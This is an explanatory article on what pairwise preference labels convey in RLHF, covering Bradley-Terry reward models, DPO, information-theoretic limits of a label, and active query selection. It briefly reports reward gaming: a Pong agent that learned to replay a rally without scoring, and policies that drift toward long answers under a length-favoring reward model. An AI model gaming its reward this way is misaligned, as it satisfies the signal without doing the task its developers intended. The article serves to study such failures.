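# What a single preference comparison can and cannot communicate to a learner

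## Four ways an evaluator can tell a learner what is better

A pairwise comparison is a judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better than the other. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect many such judgments and train on them, mostly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a tone is kind. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes a response good, but for the same reason, a comparison records only which response won, not why or by how much.

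The *evaluator* is the person or model that judges the responses. An *annotator* is an evaluator paid to label data. The *learner* is the model or algorithm that trains on the judgments. The *intent* is the standard that the evaluator, or whoever instructs the evaluator, thinks responses should meet. It may be unwritten or fill many pages of guidelines, but the learner can access it only through the feedback.

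### One question, two responses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the date of the Peace of Westphalia. Response A reads, "The Peace of Westphalia dates from October 1648. It comprised two treaties, negotiated at Münster and Osnabrück, and it ended the Thirty Years' War in the Holy Roman Empire." Response B reads, "Possibly 1658, but I'm not certain." A is correct, long and confident, while B is wrong, short and hedged. Assume the evaluator intends to reward only factual accuracy.

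Anyone can look up this date, so the example is not typical of preference data, but it is clear which response is better. However, an evaluator who favors long or confident answers would also pick A. An evaluator can communicate a judgment of this pair in four forms.

| Form | What the evaluator judges | Feedback in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Two responses to one prompt | A is better than B. |
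| Rating | One response, on a fixed scale | A: 5 out of 5. B: 1 out of 5. |
| Rationale | Two responses, with a reason for the choice | "A is better because it gives the right year." |
| Critique | One response, in words | On B: "The year is wrong. The treaties date from 1648." |

A comparison is *ordinal* feedback: it gives an order and no distances. Ratings are meant to be *cardinal*, which means that the size of the differences counts too, and the four points between A and B stand for the *preference strength*, or how much better A is. The two written forms are easy to mix up. A rationale explains a choice, so it needs a pair. A critique needs only one response, and an evaluator can write one about the winner as well: "The date is right, but the user asked for nothing else, so cut the second sentence." (Usage varies here. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement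 Learning from Human Feedback*, count a bare "good" or "bad" on a single piece of behavior as critique.)

Real datasets often combine the forms. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each of two responses from one to five on helpfulness, correctness and other attributes. They then indicated which response was better and by how much, on a scale running from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other with no option for a tie, and wrote a justification. The justifications averaged 483 characters. The guidelines for the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), limited them to one or two sentences, and the average fell to 215 characters.

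Critiques are longer, and in *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked for two to ten sentences, or 50 to 250 words, on the helpfulness of a single response. Each critique had to open with a verdict between "not" and "perfectly" helpful, so it also contained a coarse rating. A separate pool of annotators then used the critiques to rewrite the responses. A critique can locate a factual error, whereas a low mark for correctness does not, and this matters a good deal if the response is thousands of words long. A comparison is even less specific because it combines every criterion into one verdict, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

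### From a comparison to a trained model

Training on comparisons usually starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard steps that follow.

Developers first give the model a prompt, here the Westphalia question, and sample two responses, A and B. An evaluator then picks the better one, and the training record consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Some developers have annotators mark degrees of preference, for instance on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training.

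Next comes the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. It is typically a language model with one extra layer on top that produces the number. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two responses. Evaluators supplied no scores, only a winner, so the developers need an assumption that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

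P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds. Only the gap matters, so scores of 2 and 0 lead to the same prediction as scores of 102 and 100, and a reward model's score for a single response has no meaning on its own. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make the same point more formally in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, where they explain that real comparisons need not come from any underlying scores and work out the conditions under which the formula fits.

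Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the evaluators' choices. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, −log P(preferred beats rejected), and adjusts the model to lower it. Suppose evaluators preferred A to B, and the untrained reward model gives both the same score. The loss is then −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Once A leads by three points, the loss is about 0.05 and there is little left to gain from this pair. The loss depends only on the size of the lead, so the model can lower it by giving higher scores either to correct dates or to longer answers.

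The difference shows up in the last stage, when the reward model has to score responses that no evaluator has seen. The model in training is now called the *policy*. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In symbols, the policy maximizes the average of

r(response) − β × (divergence from the starting model),

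where β sets the price of drifting away from the model that the developers began with. They charge this price because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it trained on. Under a reward model that favors length, the policy will move toward long answers to questions about dates, whether or not the dates are right.

A reward that captures only part of the goal can produce odd behavior even in a simple game. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a program to play Pong from comparisons of short clips. When they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same rally over and over. To address this, they kept collecting comparisons as the program's behavior changed.

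Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, adjusts the policy directly, without a separate reward model. It makes A more likely and B less likely than they were under the starting model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces r with β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

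Both routes are in use in 2026. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, describes DPO as a standard alternative for open-weight models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a reward model instead, because it can score what the policy currently writes, while DPO works from a fixed set of pairs. The recipe uses an existing open reward model rather than collecting new labels, so it inherits whatever intent guided the labeling behind that model.

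Developers now use comparisons alongside automatic checks. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA did most of the reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, then ran RLHF as a separate stage to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of the interaction. For part of its successor's training, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA added newly collected preference data and used a reward model to compare each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from another developer's model. Answers to the Westphalia question could be checked against an answer key, which leaves comparisons for the qualities that have no key and for which an intent is hardest to spell out.

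### Why comparisons became the usual form

Developers could have asked for ratings from the start and trained a reward model to predict them. The best-known reason for using comparisons instead comes from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who say they chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. They trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function.

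That was one team's reason for using comparisons, based on its experience with short clips of moving figures, and it isn't a settled finding. The paper does include an experiment that tests comparisons against scores, but the feedback came from a program that knew the true reward, not from people. The program supplied either the winner of each pair or the exact totals. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The experiment is therefore evidence about which feedback suits a learning algorithm, but it doesn't test how reliably people choose or score.

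The claim has nevertheless become a standard premise. Pukdee and colleagues open their 2026 paper with it, and Kaufmann and colleagues also regard comparisons as generally easier to supply than ratings, though they add that each label conveys relatively little information. The claim often appears alongside a different argument, which Lambert describes as a core intuition behind preference data, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is plausible, and it is a reason to ask people to judge answers instead of writing them. But it doesn't favor comparisons over ratings or critiques, because those don't require writing an answer from scratch either.

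Habit probably explains some of the rest. The Bradley-Terry loss takes a winner and a loser as input, and a developer with a working pipeline for pairs has little reason to rebuild it. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law" and describes written feedback as a richer signal that is harder to collect and not often used extensively.

Cost is a serious constraint for all four forms. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000, and larger ones can reach millions. Several annotators may have to judge the same item; in both of the NVIDIA projects that Wang and colleagues describe, three to five did. Labeling also includes the time needed to reach a judgment as well as the time to record it. An annotator who does not know when the Peace of Westphalia took place has to look it up before choosing A responsibly,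 and then needs only a few more seconds to write "B has the wrong year." On a question of taste, the choice may be quick and the reason slow to put into words. The Bradley-Terry formula also has no place for text, so training on written reasons requires another method.

The person who sets up the training therefore has to weigh how well each form of feedback conveys the intent, for a given task and set of evaluators, against the resources needed to collect and use it.

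## What one label says

Suppose the learner receives the label "A is better" for the Westphalia pair, where A is correct, long and confident and B is wrong, short and hedged. The label does not show whether the evaluator rewards correctness, length or confidence. Length and confidence are realistic possibilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

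### Updating on one choice

Bayes' rule gives the learner a way to weigh the hypotheses. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use it for robots that work out what a person wants from the person's choices:

probability after the label ∝ P(label | hypothesis) × probability before the label

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/3. Evaluators sometimes make mistakes, so we assume that under each hypothesis, the favored response has a 0.9 chance of winning and the other has a 0.1 chance.

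All three hypotheses predict that the evaluator prefers A. Each therefore gets 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3, and dividing by the total of 0.9 gives 1/3 again. The learner has therefore learned nothing from the label about what the evaluator rewards. A fourth hypothesis, that the evaluator likes place names, would fit the label equally well, since A mentions Münster and B does not.

In a second pair for the same question, Response C reads, "October 1648, I think." Response D reads, "The Peace of Westphalia dates from October 1658. Two treaties made up the settlement, and together they ended the Thirty Years' War." Suppose the evaluator chooses C, which is correct, short and hedged, over D, which is wrong, long and confident.

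| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of choosing C | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.82 |
| Length | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.367, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Correctness is now well ahead. Length and confidence are still tied because the longer response was also the more confident one in both pairs. Only a pair that separates the two could break the tie. If the evaluator had chosen D, correctness would have dropped to 0.05, and length and confidence would each have risen to 0.47.

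### Why the limit is one bit

Information theory measures such gains in *bits*. One bit is what a learner gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely and the answer is reliable. If the learner expects one outcome with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, its uncertainty about the label, called the *entropy*, is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

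The learner's uncertainty about the label is highest at q = 1/2, where it equals 1 bit, and the label cannot teach the learner more than the learner was unsure of. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves more generally that a choice among N candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, so a choice among eight conveys at most three bits and a choice between two at most one. Yang, Jun and colleagues object in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) that a person has to watch two whole robot movements to supply that one bit.

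The limit applies to the average information gained from a label. If a learner gives A a 99% predicted probability of being picked and the evaluator picks B, the learner may need a large update. But under that prediction, B is picked only once in a hundred labels, and the average gain from such a label is at most 0.08 bits.

Most labels carry less than their entropy, because part of the uncertainty concerns the evaluator's slips. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract that part:

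expected information = H(label) − average of H(label | hypothesis)

For the first pair, the learner assigns A a probability of 0.9, so the entropy is H(0.9) = 0.47 bits. Each hypothesis also gives A a probability of 0.9, so the second term is 0.47 bits as well, and the label provides zero information about which hypothesis is true.

For the second pair, the chance of C is the total from the table, 0.367. The arithmetic is:

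- H(0.367) = 0.367 × 1.447 + 0.633 × 0.659 = 0.948
- H(0.9) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469
- expected information = 0.948 − 0.469 = 0.479, or about 0.48 bits

Identifying one of three equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and a single label carries at most one bit, so one label could not have been enough even from an evaluator who makes no mistakes. The next label on a pair of the same kind would provide less information, about a third of a bit, because the learner can now partly predict the answer. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) predicts that labels generally become less informative as a learner comes to know the reward.

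Noise reduces the information quickly. The table repeats the calculation for the second pair with more and less reliable evaluators.

| Chance of choosing the favored response | Entropy of the label | Part due to noise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

The label is hardest to predict in the top row, where it gives the learner no information. Xing (2026) makes this point about human feedback in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, where an inattentive evaluator produces labels that look random. In Xing's model, halving an already low level of attention cuts the information per label to about a quarter.

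Designers of learning algorithms have made this mistake. Bıyık and colleagues examined a popular method that shows a person the pair whose answer would eliminate the most hypotheses. They proved that a pair of identical options gets the best possible score, although no answer to it could teach the learner anything. Similarly, a robot unsure how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second is better because the answer would split the range neatly, even though nobody can answer the question.

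### What the label leaves out

The label omits the evaluator's reason. An evaluator who checked the year and one who merely liked the longer answer both give the label "A is better".

The label also omits how much better A was. If B had said 1649, A would have been slightly more accurate, and if B had denied that the treaty existed, A would have been far better, but the label would be the same. Xing measured how much a choice reveals about the size of such a gap, using an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, and fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. Judging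 angles is very different from judging prose, but annotation software could record response times too.

Sometimes an evaluator hardly prefers either response. If both give October 1648 and differ only in word order, an evaluator who must choose one may choose differently when the same pair comes up again, as *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) points out. This is common. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, Xing counted 31% as ties. A form without a tie option would have recorded each of these as a win for one model.

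A forced choice can also hide a conflict. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish a person who does not care whether a runaway trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag from one who has to choose between their mother and a thousand strangers. Neither can give a decisive answer, the first because of indifference and the second because of conflict. Someone comparing chatbot replies might face the second kind of difficulty when choosing between a blunt, accurate reply to a frightened patient and a gentle, vague one.

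Xing adds a more worrying case for training, in which one response is much better but the evaluator can't easily see why. Xing's model multiplies the true gap in quality by the evaluator's attention, and the product determines the odds of each choice. A gap of 0.2 with attention at 1 gives the better response a 55% chance of winning. So does a gap of 2 with attention at 0.1, as when one of two fluent answers contains a well-hidden error. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as near-ties.

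Some developers let evaluators decline to choose. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, learners commonly treat "equal" as an even chance that either option is preferred, and discard pairs marked "incomparable". In simulations described in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), learning from "About Equal" responses instead of ignoring them improved the learned reward in three of four tasks and made little difference in the fourth.

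The label also doesn't show whether either response is acceptable. Suppose two responses both give the wrong date for a treaty. An evaluator may prefer the one that is closer, and the training record will then list a wrong date as the preferred response. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a comparison service that avoids this by letting evaluators answer "both good" or "both bad" instead of choosing a response. Later processing can still discard this information. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of votes on pairs of chatbot replies, records when a voter rejects both replies but scores that outcome as zero, the same as a loss. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) notes that annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark both responses as invalid, and that the developers dropped those pairs before training.

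Finally, the label covers only one prompt, so the learner has to guess how far the judgment extends. An evaluator who prefers a confident answer about 1648 may want a hedged one to "Will it rain in Münster on this day next year?" Flanigan and Si's other concern is that some standards apply across prompts. Suppose an evaluator wants a chatbot to treat rival political parties alike. Whether it should refuse to write a joke about one party then depends on what it does when asked for a joke about the other, and the evaluator can't express that condition by comparing two responses to the first request.

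### How training fills the gaps

A reward model has to return a number for every response, so fitting one to a label means putting some value on the strength that the evaluator never gave. With g for the gap r(A) − r(B), the Bradley-Terry loss is:

loss = log(1 + exp(−g))

The slope of this loss is −1 / (1 + exp(g)), which is negative for every finite g, so a larger gap always fits the label better. The loss is 0.0025 at a gap of 6 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it approaches zero without reaching it. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed labels most probable, therefore has no finite solution here. It pushes the gap up without limit and the predicted chance that A wins toward 100%, even if the evaluator chose by tossing a coin. The three-hypothesis calculation avoided this only because it fixed that chance at 0.9 in advance, which corresponds to a gap of about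 2.2.

A few more labels may not help. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a pair in which the better response wins 80% of the time. With three independent labels, there is a 51% chance (0.8 cubed) that all three favor it. If they do, the best-fitting gap is again infinite, and the optimal policy under DPO never produces the losing response, however high developers set β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

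In real training runs, the gap between scores stays well short of infinity. A reward model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so it can't adjust one gap freely, and developers stop training early or penalize large scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this kind of imperfect fitting protects reward-model training in practice, and that DPO loses the protection because it skips the reward model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty to the training objective and proves that the optimum is then finite.

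The penalty also determines how large the gap becomes. With a penalty of g²/2 added to the loss for the Westphalia pair, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.40, which gives A a 60% chance of winning under the model. With a penalty of g²/20, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.63, and the chance is 84%. The evaluator's label is the same in both cases, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from the penalty the developer chose.

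The label also doesn't determine the zero point of the scores, because a constant c added to both cancels: (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the constant can differ for every prompt. If both Westphalia scores dropped by 50 while the scores for the question about rain stayed the same, the model would predict every choice exactly as before. The labels therefore provide no basis for comparing scores across prompts.

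The missing zero point matters when a developer has a model write several responses and delivers the one with the highest score. If all of them are bad, the user gets the least bad one. Rho and Lee found that such failures more than doubled as the number of responses per prompt rose from 1 to 32. They propose letting evaluators reject all the responses and giving that rejection a score of zero. A response's score is then the logarithm of the odds that an evaluator would choose it rather than reject all the responses, so a positive score means "acceptable for this prompt". In their test on the sentiment of film reviews, using this threshold to withhold poor responses cut the failures by 70%.

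### What a comparison conveys well

A single label records only that this evaluator chose A on this pair. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) argues that losing the absolute values is not only a weakness, because many judgments are already comparative. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a person who scores a single response still compares it with something, usually the system's recent outputs. A pairwise comparison shows the evaluator what to compare against, so the developer can control that standard.

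Comparisons are useful largely because evaluators don't have to explain their preferences. Suppose a user asks for a short message to a colleague whose father has died. One response reads, "I'm so sorry about your dad. No need to reply to this." The other reads, "Please accept my condolences. Grief is a natural process, and it often lasts a year or more." Many people would choose the first at once and then struggle to say what rule they had applied. "Leave out facts about grief" fits this pair, but it would be a bad rule if the colleague had asked how long grief lasts. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people can find it more intuitive to judge a concrete instance than abstract features. The simulated backflip was hard to define by hand, and they count such tasks among the main reasons for using human feedback.

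An unexplained choice is still useful under Bayes' rule because the update depends on how probable each hypothesis made the choice, not on the evaluator's explanation. Someone who reliably recognizes tact but cannot describe it provides as much information through their choices as someone who can explain it in detail. The learner doesn't need a word for tact either, only a way to compute a score that rises and falls with it. A reward model built on a large language model has a good chance of doing this because the language model was trained on a great deal of human writing.

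But unspoken preferences of every kind reach the learner in the same way. An evaluator may intend to reward accuracy and still favor a firm tone, a preference they would disown if anyone pointed it out. On the Westphalia pair, that preference and the intent lead to the same choice.

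## What further comparisons can and cannot clear up

Reward models are trained on many labels, which together settle part of what a single label leaves open. Repeated choices show how often evaluators prefer one response to another, and well-chosen pairs can separate the effect of accuracy from that of length or a firm tone. But some facts about evaluators are not reflected in any label, so collecting more labels cannot reveal them.

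### What pooled labels determine

If 1,000 evaluators compare the same two responses and 800 choose A, their labels give a preference rate of 80% for A, whereas a single label gives only one evaluator's choice. Pukdee and colleagues call the full set of these rates, one for each prompt and pair of responses, the *conditional preference distribution*, and treat it as the information that comparison data contains. In practice most pairs get only a few labels, so the learner has to estimate the rates by generalizing from similar pairs.

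A Bradley-Terry reward model reduces the rates to one score per response, which works only if the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A has to beat C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. If evaluators choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three rates.

Pukdee and colleagues describe one way of collecting data that always satisfies the condition. For each prompt, the developer draws the winner from a pool of good responses and, independently, the loser from a pool of bad ones. The correct score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the winners to its share of the losers. A response that makes up 3% of the winners and 1% of the losers gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1.

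When the rates don't fit, training still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the predicted rates from these scores are as close as possible to the real ones on average, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Closeness here is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. The mix of pairs can therefore change the ranking. Suppose two thirds of evaluators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives every response the same score. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and 10% are between each of the other pairs, A ranks first, C second and B last. The model then gives C a 43% chance against A, although evaluators choose C 67% of the time.

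More data of the same kind does not remove this error. In a simulation that Pukdee and colleagues built to violate the formula, the predicted rates were off by an average of 10.2 percentage points after 128 comparisons and were still off by 6.6 points after 131,072. With data that followed the formula, the error after 131,072 comparisons was 2.8 points.

### Why some datasets teach more than others

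Even if the formula holds, the number of labels needed varies widely. Pukdee and colleagues trace this to two properties of the data, which they call margin and connectivity.

The *margin* is the true gap between the scores of two responses. A learned gap always contains some error, but the learner still orders the two responses correctly if the error is smaller than the margin. An error of 0.5 can reverse a true gap of 0.2 but not a gap of 2. To test this, the researchers spaced a set of artificial scores evenly without changing their order, which widened the narrowest gaps. The learner then ranked more pairs correctly, and it improved most when it had few comparisons.

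*Connectivity* describes how well the pairs in the data determine the comparisons that will matter later. Suppose evaluators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two groups. A million labels would determine the score gap within each group but not whether A is better than C, because adding 10 to the scores of both C and D would not change the model's predictions for either labeled pair. Comparisons between B and C would link the groups, but any error in the estimated gap between B and C would affect every comparison across the groups.

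A reward model also links responses through the features they share, and the same problem can arise, as it did with length and confidence in the Westphalia pairs. A simple reward model might multiply length by one weight and confidence by another, then add the results. If the two responses in every pair differ by the same amount in length as in confidence, weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all produce identical predictions for these pairs, so no number of them can distinguish between the weights.

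For a model of this kind, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how the feature differences vary together, adjusted for the responses on which the developer will use the model. If each difference is written as +1 or −1, and length and confidence vary independently in use, the matrix has ones on its diagonal and the average product of the two differences off the diagonal. Its smallest eigenvalue is therefore 1 minus the absolute value of that average.

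| Share of pairs in which length and confidence point in opposite directions | Average product | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.0 |

Pukdee and colleagues' upper bound on the squared error of the learned gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity. Raising connectivity from 10% to 50% reduces the bound to a fifth of its size, and without any separating pairs there is no finite bound.

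They also calculated connectivity for real data. For each of four public datasets, they trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback, which covers general instruction following.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
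| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, so they include little of what the test covers. SHP did better than both despite its smaller margins. But these are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. Connectivity looks useful as a warning about poor coverage, but not precise enough to rank datasets. The test labels came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model, not with people.

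### Pairs that isolate one difference

Two responses sampled from a language model usually differ in many ways. The responses in a *minimal pair* differ in only one, for example "The Peace of Westphalia dates from October 1648" and the same sentence with 1658. If evaluators consistently choose the sentence with 1648, the reason can't be its length, tone or mention of a place.

This protection makes each label less informative. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the three hypotheses are equally likely, and that an evaluator who cares only about length or confidence picks at random between the two sentences. A label on the minimal pair then carries about 0.13 bits. A label on the second Westphalia pair carried 0.48 bits, because every hypothesis made a firm prediction and the predictions conflicted. But that calculation assumed the list of hypotheses was complete, and a minimal pair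 also guards against explanations that nobody thought to list.

Minimal pairs can also leave it unclear which qualities matter more to evaluators. Suppose evaluators always choose the correct year when only the year differs, and always choose the firm tone when only the tone differs. Their labels don't show which they would give up if the two conflicted. A developer who wants accuracy to take priority needs some pairs in which the accurate response is less appealing.

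Writing such pairs by hand is slow, so some developers generate them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a prompt, then rewrite a response so that one quality gets better or worse. The results are *counterfactual pairs*, meant to show the same response with only that quality changed. In practice other properties change too, since a clearer explanation may also be longer. The researchers therefore take pairs of responses, attach an unrelated question to them, and label each pair a tie. If the question is about baking bread, two answers about Westphalia are both irrelevant, so neither should get credit for its length.

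On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, this raised the average accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model from 83.5% to 85.5% over an earlier method of adding artificial pairs. The accuracy of a model that compares two responses directly rose from 82.5% to 87.8%. Training with the rewritten pairs alone worked less well than adding ties. The gains came mainly in safety and reasoning, and accuracy on ordinary chat often fell slightly.

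However, no evaluator chose between the rewritten responses. The list of qualities that count came from the language model, and the direction of the rewrite determined the label. Such pairs convey the developer's intent only as far as that list matches it.

Pukdee and colleagues also warn that if a developer produces the winner by editing the loser, the two are no longer independent draws, and the Bradley-Terry formula may not fit. Independence guarantees a fit, but the formula can also fit without it. If each response appears in only one pair and neither response always wins, some set of scores will match the win rates exactly. The larger risk may be that isolated pairs give the learner little basis for comparing one edited response with another.

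### Choosing the next pair

Developers can also let the learner pick pairs as training proceeds, an approach called *active learning*. Bıyık and colleagues have the learner calculate the expected information for each candidate pair and choose the one with the highest value. The best question depends on the answers so far. The table shows the expected information, in bits, for two possible next questions after the evaluator has compared C (correct, short, hedged) with D (wrong, long, confident).

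| Next pair | If the evaluator chose C | If the evaluator chose D |
|---|---|---|
| Another pair like C and D | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Long and hedged against short and confident, both correct | 0.10 | 0.50 |

After a choice of C, correctness is the leading hypothesis, and the learner benefits from testing it again. The learner would gain little from the other pair, because an evaluator who cares about correctness would have no basis for choosing between two correct responses. After a choice of D, correctness is nearly ruled out, and the learner gains more by separating length from confidence.

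Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's value, for example for the evaluator's time, and prove that the learner should stop once no remaining pair's value exceeds its penalty. One version of the penalty favors pairs that differ mainly in a single feature, because a person may find them easier to interpret. In their user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 about a real robot. They found the questions chosen for expected information easier than those chosen to eliminate the most hypotheses, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behavior the robot learned from the expected-information questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines the method with demonstrations. The robot forms an initial estimate from what a person has shown it, then refines that estimate with comparisons.

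Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that labels should instead go to pairs whose order is uncertain, whereas common designs focus on uncertainty about the size of the gap. If the learner knows that A leads B by between 1 and 5 points, the size of the gap is very uncertain but the order is clear. If it puts another pair's gap between −0.2 and 0.8, the range is narrower but the order is still in doubt, so the next label should go to that pair. On both real and synthetic data, their methods learned more than existing ones from the same number of labels. However, evaluators answer almost at random when a pair is close to a true tie. Getting its order right may take many labels and make little difference to anyone using the chatbot.

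With language models, the gains from active learning have been harder to find. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with DPO, collecting new labels from reward models and language-model judges as the policy changed. Choosing the pairs brought no consistent improvement over drawing them at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The clearest benefit was stability when they trained one small model for harmlessness. Some runs with random pairs lost much of their general ability, while the runs with chosen pairs kept theirs.

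The rule they tested picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, and then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. Zhao and Jun recommend almost the opposite, so the result counts against this rule more than against active learning in general. The experiment measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses. It did not test how well a method separates accuracy from a confident tone, and a method could do better than random at that even if it did no better on the judge's preferences.

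### Asking about single features

Instead of looking for a pair that isolates a feature, a developer can ask the evaluator about the feature directly. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tried this on an artificial task in which people choose mushrooms that differ in texture, color, shape, height, weight and smell. In its fullest form, a query has three parts:

- Which mushroom is better overall?
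- Which mushroom is better on each feature?
- Which features mattered to the choice?

The third answer lets the learner generate new training pairs. If a person mentions only color, the learner assumes that the other features didn't matter, swaps their values between the two mushrooms, and keeps the same winner. With five unmentioned features that all differ, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 sets of swaps, so one answer can yield 31 additional pairs. The learner swaps only the values in this pair and does not assume that an unmentioned feature, such as weight, never matters to this person.

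In simulations with perfect answers, the feature questions and the swaps each helped the learner find the right reward from fewer examples, and using both worked best. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward. Using both also beat plain comparisons on a flight-booking task with eight features, where real people provided the descriptions and GPT-4 identified which features they referred to.

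The researchers then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of query, and gave each person 30 mushroom queries. The full query again produced the most accurate reward models, especially when few features mattered. People who answered only the overall and per-feature questions took longer than people who made plain comparisons, and found the task harder. For the full query, the differences in time and frustration were not statistically significant.

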